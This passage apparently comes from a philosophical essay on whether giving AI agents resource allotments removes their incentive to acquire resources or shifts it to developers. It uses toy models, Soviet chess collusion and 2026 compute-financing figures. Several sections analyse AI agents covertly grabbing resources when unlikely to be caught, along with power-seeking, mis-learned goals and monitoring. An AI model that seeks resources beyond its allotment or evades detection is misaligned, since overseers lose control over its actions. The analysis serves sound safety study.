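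Drexler also used the orthogonality thesis, a familiar premise of the alarming argument, against that argument. If any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, as the thesis claims, then a highly intelligent system can have a bounded goal that gives it little reason to accumulate anything. He also did not think that a loose system of services would turn itself into a wilful agent in order to acquire resources. He called the argument that it would essentially circular, presumably because only a system that already wanted resources would take steps to acquire them.

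He left open how many tasks resemble translation, and warned of enormous risks if the same broad knowledge went into autonomous corporations that maximise profit without constraint. There is demand for such systems, because someone who wants more money would pay well for an agent that simply makes it, and a set of bounded services doesn't offer quite the same thing.

Four years after the report, Drexler thought its general picture of AI development still fitted quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had expected. He returned to the theme in a November 2025 newsletter essay, which Henson (2025) forwarded to a mailing list as *Fwd: Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. In the essay's subtitle, he traces our intuitions about intelligence to biological evolution, which produced every intelligence we had known. That may well explain why people expect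 an AI to be acquisitive. But developers now also build language models into agents that plan how to reach a user's objective and carry out the plan. Such an agent can still have a budget and a deadline, but during a long job it faces many more choices about resources than a translator does.

### How much an allotment changes

In an invented example, a performer wins with probability 0.60 if it has one unit of compute, 0.70 if it has two and 0.75 if it has four. It can double its compute by its own efforts, but the time and trouble are as bad for it as a 0.07 drop in its win probability.

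With one unit of compute, the performer has a reason to seek a doubling, because it would add 0.10 to its probability of winning and the drawback of acquiring it is equivalent to losing only 0.07. With two units, the next doubling would add only 0.05, so the performer does better to continue the game with what it has. An institution that provides two units at the start therefore removes the performer's reason to seek more. The performer also benefits, since it wins with probability 0.70 without having to acquire the compute, whereas acquiring the same amount itself would have left it with the equivalent of 0.63.

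If the cost falls to 0.03, a performer at two units has a reason to seek compute again even though its allotment hasn't changed, because the doubling still gains 0.05.

A simple curve passes through all three win probabilities:

$$V(x) = 0.80 - \frac{0.20}{x}.$$

On this curve, doubling from $x$ units gains $V(2x) - V(x) = 0.10/x$. The performer has a reason to double its compute only while that gain exceeds the cost, which means only while

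$$x < \frac{0.10}{c}.$$

| Cost of a doubling | Allotment that removes the reason to seek one |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | about 1.4 units |
| 0.03 | about 3.3 units |
| 0.01 | 10 units |
| 0.001 | 100 units |
| 0 | none is large enough |

An allotment therefore weakens the incentive without removing it, and when acquisition is nearly free, only a very large allotment makes the gain from acquiring more too small to be worthwhile. Moving from 4 units to 100 raises the win probability by less than 0.05, so the institution would be paying for a lot of compute that hardly improves the play. It would usually do better to keep $c$ high, for instance by not giving an agent a payment card. The example slightly overstates the institution's difficulty because it assumes that every doubling costs the same. In practice, doubling from 50 units probably costs far more than doubling from one, so the performer would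 stop sooner.

Competition can restore the incentive, because an allotment that was enough may become insufficient within a day if the opponent gets more compute. If only the ratio between the two sides' compute matters, a performer with two units drops back to 0.60 when its opponent doubles, and the performer's next doubling is worth 0.10 again. Anand's team was in roughly this position when it heard about Topalov's cluster.

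The cost can also take the form of a risk. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers an agent that can accept its present position or gamble on a more powerful one, with a probability $p$ of ending up somewhere worse than either. Suppose the performer in the example can grab a second unit, but forfeits the game if someone catches it. It gains by trying if

$$(1-p) \times 0.70 > 0.60,$$

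which holds when $p$ is below 1/7, or about 14%. If it starts with two units and could grab two more, the condition becomes $(1-p) \times 0.75 > 0.70$, and $p$ has to be below 1/15, or about 7%. The larger allotment halves the risk worth running, but a performer that is nearly certain to escape notice still has a reason to try.

### From useful to pursued

All these calculations assume that the performer acts on any reason it has. Tarsney examined what we can conclude from that assumption when we know nothing about an agent's goals. His model agent has a random utility function and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

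Some of Tarsney's results favour Omohundro. If one situation offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first than the second. If the first widens the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that, with a good deal of idealisation, money, energy and compute come close to widening an agent's options in this way.

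Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Tarsney proves this with a construction that can be applied to the last game of a chess match. Suppose a player can choose between two ways of preparing. The first lets the player rule out any one result, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets the player raise the probability of any one result to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. A player who needs only a draw will choose the first and rule out a loss, which makes winning the match certain, whereas the second would give a 4/5 chance. A player who must win will choose the second, because 3/5 is better than 1/2. Neither preparation is simply more powerful, so an observer who doesn't know the score cannot predict the choice.

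Tarsney expects better predictions about agents with a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. In the model, that chance would tempt almost any agent, except those whose prospects ($x$) are already very good or for whom seeking power is very costly ($c$). Those are the two quantities an institution can change. In a world of many competing parties, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power, he thinks we may learn relatively little from the convergence of goals about what agents will do.

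Tarsney's agent is indifferent to how it gets its power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this is where many arguments go wrong. He splits Bostrom's thesis into a claim about usefulness, which he calls Goal Realization, and a prediction about behaviour, which he calls Goal Pursuit. An argument for disaster needs an even stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that agents would pursue things like money and power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

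Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's robot robs banks because it cares only about chess. Thorstad does hope for his monthly pay, which is a kind of allotment, but he presumably still wouldn't steal if he went a month without it. His other values stop him, and they don't come from the division of labour.

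Whether AI agents have such values is a separate question. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model far from the best available, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that it could recognise a monstrous plan, but weaker evidence of what an agent does halfway through a task when it has tools to use, which experiments can test directly.

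Thorstad also objects to reasoning from what most possible agents would do. A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues shows, roughly, that for most ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes, an agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. Thorstad calls such shuffles motivationally inert. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would make most shuffles favour a crime, but it wouldn't make him any more likely to commit one. Developers also don't pick an agent's values at random.

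Training can still give an agent the wrong goals. In one of Thorstad's own examples, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks such mistakes become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations, and he notes that many of the known cases involve very simple systems. But the keys were an input and opening chests was the performance, so this agent had come to value the input for its own sake, and more keys would only have given it more to collect.

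## The case that the incentive moves to the institution

On the relocation view, somebody has to acquire the resources a performance requires, even if the performer doesn't. Stockfish never looks for a processor, and a well-supplied player may never write to a sponsor, but somebody else had to do these things. If nearly every goal gives a reason to acquire resources, then whoever takes over that task also takes over the reason for it, and may add others.

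### A single causal order

*On the implications of the practice* quotes at length a passage in which MacIntyre warns that institutions can corrupt the practices they sustain. He wrote that practice and institution characteristically form "a single causal order", in which the practice's ideals and creativity are always vulnerable to the institution's acquisitiveness, and its members' shared care for common goods to the institution's competitiveness. He thought that without justice, courage and truthfulness, practices could not resist this corruption.

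The phrase "causal order" matters because performers and the institution that supports them affect each other. Suppose a chess federation's government grant depends on medals. The players need coaches, so the federation applies for the grant. To keep it, the federation sends players to the events where they are most likely to win medals and drops the coach who works with slow developers. The grant application now affects the players' calendar and training, though they have never seen it. Moore's example is universities, which house teaching and research. He thought many British academics would recognise how exposed both are to the acquisitiveness of the university and the government.

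Grietzer hoped that a separate funding office would keep a mathematician's idea of mathematics narrow. In MacIntyre's account, the office may also change what counts as good mathematics by funding some kinds and not others.

MacIntyre is inconsistent about how much damage to expect. In *After Virtue* he insists that external goods are goods, and that nobody can despise them altogether "without a certain hypocrisy". This is close to Aristotle, who thought that a happy life needs some wealth and that wealth does harm only in excess. But MacIntyre also writes of "the corrupting power of institutions" as though any institution must corrupt the practice it supports. That is closer to Plato, whose Socrates dismisses wealth and similar advantages as "so-called goods".

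Moore and his co-author Ron Beadle defend the Aristotelian reading. They argue that good and bad institutions both pursue money, so pursuing money cannot be what makes an institution bad. They conclude that the fault must lie with managers who seek money for its own sake or to excess. They offer the fair-trade company Traidcraft as an example of a virtuous corporation, which could not exist under the Platonic reading.

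The relocation view needs only the Aristotelian reading, because an institution that seeks money in moderation still seeks money. Even a monastery must seek it. Augustine managed the worldly affairs of his monastery and complained that the work distracted him from his spiritual life, though it presumably spared the other monks some of that distraction. The two readings disagree about whether an institution's pursuit of money has a natural stopping point. For an Aristotelian, that depends on who runs the institution and what they want the money for.

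### Grandmasters who care only for money

In *Practices, Governance, and Politics*, Sinnicks (2014) imagines a world in which every chess grandmaster cares only about money and prestige. He argues that chess would still have all the features of a practice, but none of its great players would be engaged in the practice. They would have no reason not to cheat, and no reason to stay in chess if something else paid better.

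An institution can be in this position even if none of its players are. Suppose a federation cares only about titles, and all its players love the game. Fixing a result would deprive the players of the game they wanted to play, but the federation would lose nothing unless somebody found out. When such a federation takes over decisions from its players, it takes on their reasons to acquire resources but not their reasons to hold back.

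In a 1980 passage that Sinnicks quotes, MacIntyre thought something similar had happened in the thalidomide case. Doctors prescribed the drug for morning sickness, and it caused birth defects. MacIntyre held that Grünenthal, the German company that developed it, and Distillers, its British licensee, were collectively willing to do things that their employees would have been deeply shocked to be asked to do as individuals. He considered the employees generally no worse than the rest of us. In his view, some restraint was lost when responsibility passed from individuals to the corporation.

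Scruples keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, but in a company the people with scruples may not make the decisions, and each employee may handle too small a part of the plan to object to the whole. One scandal can't show how often this happens, and MacIntyre was interpreting the case rather than tracing who knew what. Still, the scandal is a reason not to assume that an institution made up of decent people will acquire resources decently.

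Sinnicks does not think institutions have to turn out this way. MacIntyre wrote that making and sustaining forms of human community, and therefore institutions, is itself a practice, which he called politics. Sinnicks takes this to cover managers who protect the work in their care from the lure of external goods, but not those who keep a merely acquisitive institution going. If he is right, fundraising can be a support practice in Grietzer's sense only in an institution that spends the money on the performance.

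### What changes when the buyer changes

A small model shows what can happen when someone else makes the decision to buy. Suppose a buyer obtains $r$ units of an input at a cost of $c$ per unit, and values the resulting performance at $B\ln r$. The logarithm means that each unit adds less than the one before. $B$ measures how much the buyer cares about the result. The buyer's net gain is

$$N(r) = B\ln r - cr.$$

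A little more of the input adds value at the rate $B/r$ and costs $c$. The buyer should therefore go on buying until the two are equal, which happens at

$$r = \frac{B}{c}.$$

The numbers below are invented.

| Buyer | $B$ | $c$ | Units bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| The performer | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| An institution with the same aims and costs | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| An institution that also bears legal and public costs | 10 | 2 | 5 |
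| An institution that bears those costs and also wants prestige or market share | 40 | 2 | 20 |

If the institution has exactly the performer's aims and costs, it buys the same ten units the performer would have bought. A performer who receives those units has no reason to buy an eleventh, so the defusing view is right about the performer. The relocation view is right that the purchase still happens, with the institution as the buyer.

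An institution that faces lawsuits or public criticism for what it acquires buys only five units, half of the ten the performer would have bought. If the performer can still get more at a cost of 1 per unit, they have a reason to do so. The institution's caution can therefore bring back the incentive that the arrangement was supposed to remove.

The institution that also wants prestige buys twenty units, twice as many as the performer would have. Each unit costs it twice as much, but it buys more because it cares four times as much about the result. In general, handing over the decision increases the total whenever $B$ rises by a larger factor than $c$. With $c$ doubled, any $B$ above 20 is enough.

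The logarithm exaggerates these differences because it lets the value of performance grow without limit, which a chance of winning can't do. With the earlier curve, $V(x) = 0.80 - 0.20/x$, a buyer who values a win at $B$ buys $\sqrt{0.2B/c}$ units. The performer then buys about 1.4 units, the cautious institution 1 and the ambitious one 2. The order is the same, but the ambitious institution now buys twice as much as the cautious one instead of four times.

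An institution can also increase the total by taking on more performers. Twenty players with five units each use 100 units, ten times what a single player would have bought. If all twenty would have played anyway at their own expense, they would have bought 200 units, so the institution has halved the total. If it found and trained most of them itself, it has increased the total. The Soviet special schools with chess programmes presumably had both kinds of player.

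We can't determine from the algebra alone which row of the table describes a real institution. We also need to know what the institution wants, what it has to pay, and whether its wishes affect the performance.

### The short draws of 1952

The Soviet state paid its leading players and had political uses for their victories, so it is a natural place to look for a large $B$. In March 1953 the American magazine *Chess Review* published an editorial, "Syndicate Chess", about it. A series of posts on the World Chess Championship blog, which includes *Calculating Collusion* (2010), reprints the editorial in full.

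According to the editorial, the three Soviet players in the 1948 world championship tournament arrived in The Hague with a doctor, a cook and a panel of eminent analysts, seven of whom it names. The analysts worked on unfinished games and looked for answers to any new opening idea from the two non-Soviet players. Few players could have paid for such a staff themselves. The editorial grants that state support had produced great players and beautiful games, but complains that the state did not care who won, or how, so long as the winner was Russian.

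The complaint arose from the 1952 Interzonal at Saltsjöbaden, Sweden. The top finishers went on to the Candidates tournament, whose winner would play for the world title. The five Soviet entrants took the first five places and drew all ten of their games against one another, nine of them in 22 moves or fewer. Alexander Kotov, who won the event, attacked most of his foreign opponents fiercely but drew with the other Soviet players in 20, 15, 15 and 17 moves.

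At home, Soviet players tried to beat each other. The Soviet championship began at the end of November that year, and for the first time its rules forbade players to agree to a draw in under 30 moves without the arbiter's consent. Efim Geller and Mark Taimanov, two of the five from Saltsjöbaden, met again there, and Geller won their game.

Short draws help because everyone in these tournaments played everyone else, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Two equal players who draw twice score the same as if they had won one game each, and they avoid hours of strain. At the next Candidates tournament, in Zurich in 1953, nine of the fifteen players were Soviet and each pair met twice. A Soviet player therefore had 16 of his 28 games against compatriots, while a foreigner could expect 28 hard games. By agreeing to quick draws, the Soviet players could give each other rest, which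 is also an input.

In *Did the Soviets collude?* (2009), the economists Moul and Nye tested statistically whether Soviet players colluded in international tournaments. Earlier research on tournaments had ignored draws, so they included draws as a possible outcome. They used players' strength ratings and games from international qualifying tournaments and Soviet national championships between 1940 and 1978. The national championships are a useful comparison because they had no foreigners for the players to combine against. The results did not fit a model in which the Soviet players competed with one another abroad, but they did fit one in which the players drew on purpose to save effort for their other opponents.

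They then simulated the five Candidates tournaments from 1950 to 1962, all of which Soviet players won. Soviet players had a 60% chance of winning all five if they colluded and a 25% chance if they did not. In the first version of the study, from 2006, the chance with collusion was 75%, so the estimated advantage shrank considerably before publication.

If the five tournaments were equally hard and independent of each other, a 25% chance of winning all five without collusion means about a 76% chance of winning each one, and a 60% chance with collusion means about 90% for each. The Soviet players were strong favourites either way. Someone who thought collusion as likely as not, and then learned only that Soviet players had won all five, should raise their estimate to about 71%, so most of the case for collusion has to rest on the pattern of draws.

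The simulations also depend on ratings from Chessmetrics, a system that the statistician Jeff Sonas devised to rate past players. The World Chess Championship blog attacks these ratings. The 2006 version of the study gave the American Samuel Reshevsky a 27% chance of winning in Zurich without collusion and 8% with it. The study made Reshevsky the favourite because his rating, 2781, exceeded the 2765 of the Soviet player Vasily Smyslov. But in their games after the war, Smyslov beat Reshevsky four times, drew nine times and never lost. The ratings also put the Swede Gideon Ståhlberg level with three leading Soviet players, but he finished last in Zurich.

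The blog's explanation, which is plausible, is that Soviet and Western players seldom met, so the system in effect rated them on two different scales. If the ratings understate the Soviet players' strength, those players would have swept the tournaments more than 25% of the time without colluding, and collusion gained them less than the simulations suggest.

Another of the blog's objections is weaker. Moul and Nye had to leave out games in which either player lacked a rating, most of them from Soviet championships. The blog argues that the stronger player won most of the missing games, which would leave too many draws in the sample. But extra draws in Soviet championships would make an excess of draws abroad harder to find, so this bias, if it exists, probably understates the evidence for collusion.

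The blog concludes that collusion may have happened but that the study does not show it. That conclusion is fair about the size of the benefit but seems too strict about whether draws were arranged. All ten games were draws, nearly all of them very short, and this evidence does not depend on ratings.

Arranged draws do not by themselves support the relocation view, because the players may have arranged them for their own benefit. All five Soviet players at Saltsjöbaden wanted to qualify, and easy draws helped each of them. WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel* (2006), a university news release about the first version of the study, attributes the strategy to communist leaders only with a "perhaps". The statistics cannot show whether the players or the leaders wanted the draws, because the results would be recorded the same way in either case.

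A player giving up some of his own chances for the state's sake would be stronger evidence. David Bronstein, who played in Zurich, claimed many years later that this had happened there. By his account, KGB agents travelling with the Soviet players grew worried that Reshevsky would win, and pressed some of them to draw with Smyslov, who was ahead of the other Soviet players. Smyslov won, and Bronstein, Paul Keres and Reshevsky shared second place. A player who might still win the tournament has no chess reason to go easy on the leader. If Bronstein's account is true, the state replaced the players' reasons with its own, but the evidence for it is mostly his word.

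The size of the party in The Hague is better evidence than the draws that an institution with its own aims will gather more resources than its performers would. The draws show at most that such an institution can also affect how its performers use the resources they are given.

### One agent or two

*Chess Review* described the Soviet players as having become a team, rather than individuals, for the purposes of a tournament. If a performer and an institution can form a single agent, the relocation view becomes simpler, because the incentive stays with an agent that includes both.

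In *Group agency*, the philosophers List and Pettit ask whether companies, churches and states are genuine agents or just collections of people that only appear unified. They argue that some groups are agents over and above their members, and that this needn't be mysterious. A company can have a goal, such as providing a service at a profit, and its departments can pursue it across many different situations even as employees come and go.

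When a group votes, its decision can differ from what most of its members want. Suppose a federation's committee of three is considering buying a computer cluster. All three agree that they should buy it only if it would help the players and the federation can afford it.

| Member | Would it help? | Can we afford it? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
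| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee rejects the cluster by two votes to one if it votes on the purchase itself, but buys it if it votes on the two conditions and acts on the results. The federation may have good reason to vote on the conditions, because it can then defend its decision with reasons that a majority accepts. But nobody could predict the purchase from what the members wanted to buy.

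Whether a performer belongs to such a group depends on the case. If Soviet players drew games on instructions, they were acting as members of one. A violinist and the foundation that lends the violin are clearly two agents, since the foundation also lends to other people and neither party plans the other's affairs. Stockfish takes no part in the decisions of the project that supports it, so it seems closer to the project's equipment than to one of its members.

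AI agents are harder to classify. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that organised groups and AI systems can both be non-human, goal-directed agents that make a difference to the social world. A company that runs an AI agent might then be one artificial agent with another working inside it. Philosophers have not settled whether an AI system can be a member of a group agent. The programme of the Institute for Ethics in AI's conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* listed this among the questions for discussion.

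If the performer and institution form one agent, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument applies to the pair, since their model doesn't require its one decision-maker to be a single person or program. It would hardly matter that the performer has no interest in acquiring resources, just as a person's hands don't need to feel hungry for the person to look for food.

But calling the pair one agent doesn't tell us how much it will acquire. The pair has its own $B$ and $c$, which may differ from those the performer would have had alone. A modest player and an ambitious state might together buy twenty units, while an ambitious player and a nervous charity might buy five. If the performer and the institution are two agents, those same numbers describe the institution's purchases, and a performer who gets five units but would have bought ten has a grievance. Whether the pair is one agent therefore matters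 more for deciding whom to hold responsible than for predicting how much will be bought.

### Courts, taxes, votes and lenders

Someone who favours the defusing view can concede that the incentive moves and still think the move worthwhile. Omohundro's robot robs banks, and no institution is accountable for it. A federation or a company has premises, accounts and officers, and people can sue it, tax it, outvote it or refuse to lend to it.

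The case for suing the institution does not depend on finding a guilty individual. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that groups organised well enough to count as moral agents can themselves bear responsibility, and that this supports holding corporations liable in civil and even criminal law. Otherwise, when many people cause a harm together, the individuals might receive less blame than the harm deserves. The thalidomide companies, as MacIntyre described them, would be an example.

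These restraints affect different parts of the model. Damages or taxes that grow with the amount acquired increase $c$. If the ambitious institution buys 20 units when $c$ is 2, doubling $c$ to 4 brings the amount back to 10. Voters who remove officials obsessed with prestige reduce $B$. A lender who refuses further credit sets a ceiling, so an institution that can finance only eight units buys eight, even if it wants more.

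A penalty of fixed size has much less effect. Suppose the ambitious institution must pay a sum $F$ if it acquires anything at all. Its net gain becomes

$$40\ln r - 2r - F,$$

which is still highest at $r = 20$, because $F$ is the same for every amount. Without the penalty the institution gains about 80 from its twenty units. If staying out altogether is worth nothing to it, it will pay any $F$ below 80 and buy exactly as much as before. A flat fine or licence fee can therefore be large and change nothing except who has the money.

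Sinnicks makes a broader case for rules imposed from outside. A regulator is less likely than a manager to feel pressure to cut corners for external rewards, though regulators can be corrupt too. Rules can also bind all competitors. An organisation that holds back alone may lose out to rivals that don't, and Sinnicks warns that without effective regulation this can become a race to the bottom. MacIntyre disliked the modern state and saw regulation as a substitute for morality, but he admitted that regulation was the best we could do in the society we have.

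Chess had an outside body of this kind in FIDE, and it did restrain the Soviet federation. After Saltsjöbaden, nine of the twelve players due to play in the 1953 Candidates tournament were Soviet, and FIDE added three from other countries. It later limited how many Soviet players could advance from an Interzonal, and it replaced the Candidates tournament with a series of matches. A match has only two players, so nobody else can help one of them by drawing quickly. After Viktor Korchnoi defected in 1976, the Soviet federation pressed FIDE to exclude him from the Candidates matches. *Chess, Chance and Conspiracy* (2007) says that FIDE refused, and that Korchnoi beat three Soviet players on his way to the 1978 title match.

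The weak point of the reply is that an institution can acquire influence over whatever is supposed to restrain it. *Chess Review* complained that Western federations were often too short of money to send anyone to FIDE's meetings, while the Soviet Union and its allies filled all their seats and voted together. The magazine said this bloc could dictate the time, place and conditions of important tournaments, and even who played. This account was partisan, and FIDE's later decisions show that Soviet control was incomplete. But money, status and votes are useful for almost any aim an institution might have, so the institutions with plenty of them are the hardest to restrain, even though they most need it.

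The people who apply the restraints don't necessarily want less acquisition either. A lender wants to be repaid and will finance a purchase that looks profitable. Voters may enjoy their country's victories and reward the officials who spent the most to win them. Taxes and lawsuits barely apply to a state, which collects the taxes and runs the courts. FIDE's remedies also came late. It changed the format of the Candidates only after five tournaments, which Reshevsky and other non-Soviet players could not replay.

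AI raises a further difficulty because the performer may acquire some of the resources itself. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or someone has agreed to accept liability for what it does. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to him, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous given the technical challenges, and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that agreements to transfer liability can plausibly fill the gap in responsibility only by relying on judgements of group responsibility that need their own justification.

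Even if the law always made the developer pay, liability would restrain the agent only through the developer. A company that expects to pay for whatever its agent takes has good reason to limit the agent's access and monitor its actions. If the limits fail and nobody is watching, the threat of a lawsuit does not change the agent's own $B$ or $c$.

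## Whether developers' demand for compute has limits

Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps acquiring resources because it gives up almost nothing by checking once more that it has met its goal. AI developers pay for their compute, so each of them should reach a point where more isn't worth buying. If they stop there, or if lenders, voters and governments can stop them sooner, then moving acquisition from the performer to the supporting institution has made it easier to control. If developers keep buying all the compute they can get, then companies have the same incentive to acquire resources that Omohundro worried a robot would have.

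### How a developer gets its compute

A developer can rent processing power from a cloud company, lease chips, or buy chips and install them in a building someone else runs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does all three, as it described in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026 before its first public share sale. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its main cloud suppliers. Between May and October, Anthropic also signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute. In a newer programme, partners provide the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the compute from them for $125.2 billion over five years.

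No developer earns enough to pay such sums in advance. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes how Anthropic got more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A special-purpose company borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys the chips as they arrive, and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. The remaining $4.5 billion is unprotected and is repaid last, so it earns 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt. Other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic, and Google promised to cover part of the rent if the tenant defaults.

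Anthropic also raises money directly. In November it sold shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first suggested, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). By early December the sale and a private placement had raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

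Some of the money developers spend on compute comes from their suppliers. The chip maker AMD agreed to sell Anthropic up to two gigawatts of chips and to invest up to $5 billion in it, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic, and they both compete with it and buy its products.

### From compute to revenue and back

Better models attract customers and investors, whose money buys the compute for the next models. Suppose a developer spends $K_t$ on compute in one quarter. Let $e$ be the revenue it earns per dollar of compute, $s$ the share of that revenue it spends on compute in the following quarter, and $F_t$ the outside money it adds. Its spending in the following quarter is then

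$$K_{t+1} = s\,e\,K_t + F_t.$$

Without outside money, compute spending grows only if $se > 1$, where $s$ is the share of revenue spent on compute and $e$ is the revenue earned per dollar of compute spending. Anthropic discloses $e$ as "compute efficiency". *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives it as 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, Anthropic could not have maintained its compute spending even if it had spent all its revenue on compute, so the growth depended on investors. By the second quarter of 2026, $e$ had reached 2.08, and about 48% of revenue would have been enough to maintain spending.

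The equation is too simple in one respect, because customers pay for models the developer trained months earlier. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and future models in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion cost of serving its customers.

Williams (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the next quarter in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, and Mowshowitz (2026) gives its profit margin in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The Straits Times (2026) reported OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, and Landymore (2026) reported its loss in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. The compute figures are from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, except OpenAI's plan for the year, which Epoch AI reported separately.

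| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about 11% of revenue | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Spending on compute | Nearly $10 billion | About $50 billion committed for all of 2026 |
| Growth in compute spending | About 4 times a year | About 3 times a year |

If Epoch AI counts compute as Anthropic does, Anthropic's $e$ fell to about 1.7 in the third quarter. This is an average, whereas the next purchase depends on what the next dollar will bring in. Still, any company that earned so much from an input would probably buy more of it. Airlines, for example, order planes years ahead and borrow against them. These figures show ordinary commercial investment and are little evidence of a convergent incentive.

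Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter across the industry has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. The largest operating data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimated in September, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, that its computers could draw 946 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

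Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Running an agent depends heavily on a chip's memory and on how quickly chips exchange data, and newer chips have improved in both. An October estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* suggests that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, using the best models. These figures are better evidence for the relocation view than the spending totals are. A chess player needs one player's worth of coaching, but a developer can run as many copies of an agent as its hardware allows and its customers will pay for. Even if an agent doesn't seek compute itself, the company running it may want enough to run millions more like it.

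### How far investors will go

Investors are the most common restraint on developers, and OpenAI has tested their patience. Its revenue rose by nearly half between the second and third quarters, yet its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Second-quarter revenue must have been about $6.7 billion, so costs rose from roughly $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, or about $1.25 for each extra dollar of revenue. OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue, however, fell from about $1.50 to $1.09.

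Investors are still funding developers' demand for compute. The Straits Times reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it had put off any public listing until 2027. EconoTimes describes that valuation as a reduced target. Anthropic also accepted a lower valuation than many expected, about $1.5 trillion compared with forecasts of $1.8 to $2 trillion. Investors are evidently accounting for the risk by offering lower valuations, which both companies are still willing to accept.

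Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Its evidence is good for the near term. Anthropic announced its $50 billion building programme when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and lenders supplied nearly all the money for the programme. But much of the lenders' confidence came from Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more chips. Lenders who rely on a seller's guarantee have less reason to ask whether the buyer needs so many chips.

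The suppliers' money has limits too. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Anthropic's shareholders can refuse to buy more shares, but they can do little to direct the company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as leaving the founders largely in control through a special class of share.

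Anthropic's commitments have kept growing. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion in October, and Kahn as much as $750 billion including chip leases. By 19 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). That is more than thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, although some contracts run for as long as twenty years. The $122 billion in cash and short-term investments that Tully reports, plus the proceeds of the share sales, would cover just over a quarter of the total.

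Tully found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70%, by value, of the $630 billion in contracts he examined. Many of its customers, however, can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, and as of June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. The company wrote in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It also wrote that its investments "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (quoted in Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*).

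These contracts support the relocation view more clearly than the size of the spending does. A developer that has promised to pay for compute needs more revenue, and serving the extra customers will use more compute. An agent that took what it needed would have no such debts pushing it to acquire more. In defence of moving acquisition to the institution, debt can also ruin a developer, and managers know it. But the data centres would already be running by then. If Anthropic defaulted on its TPU lease, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and somebody else would probably use them.

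### Votes, export controls and shortages

American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026, by a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

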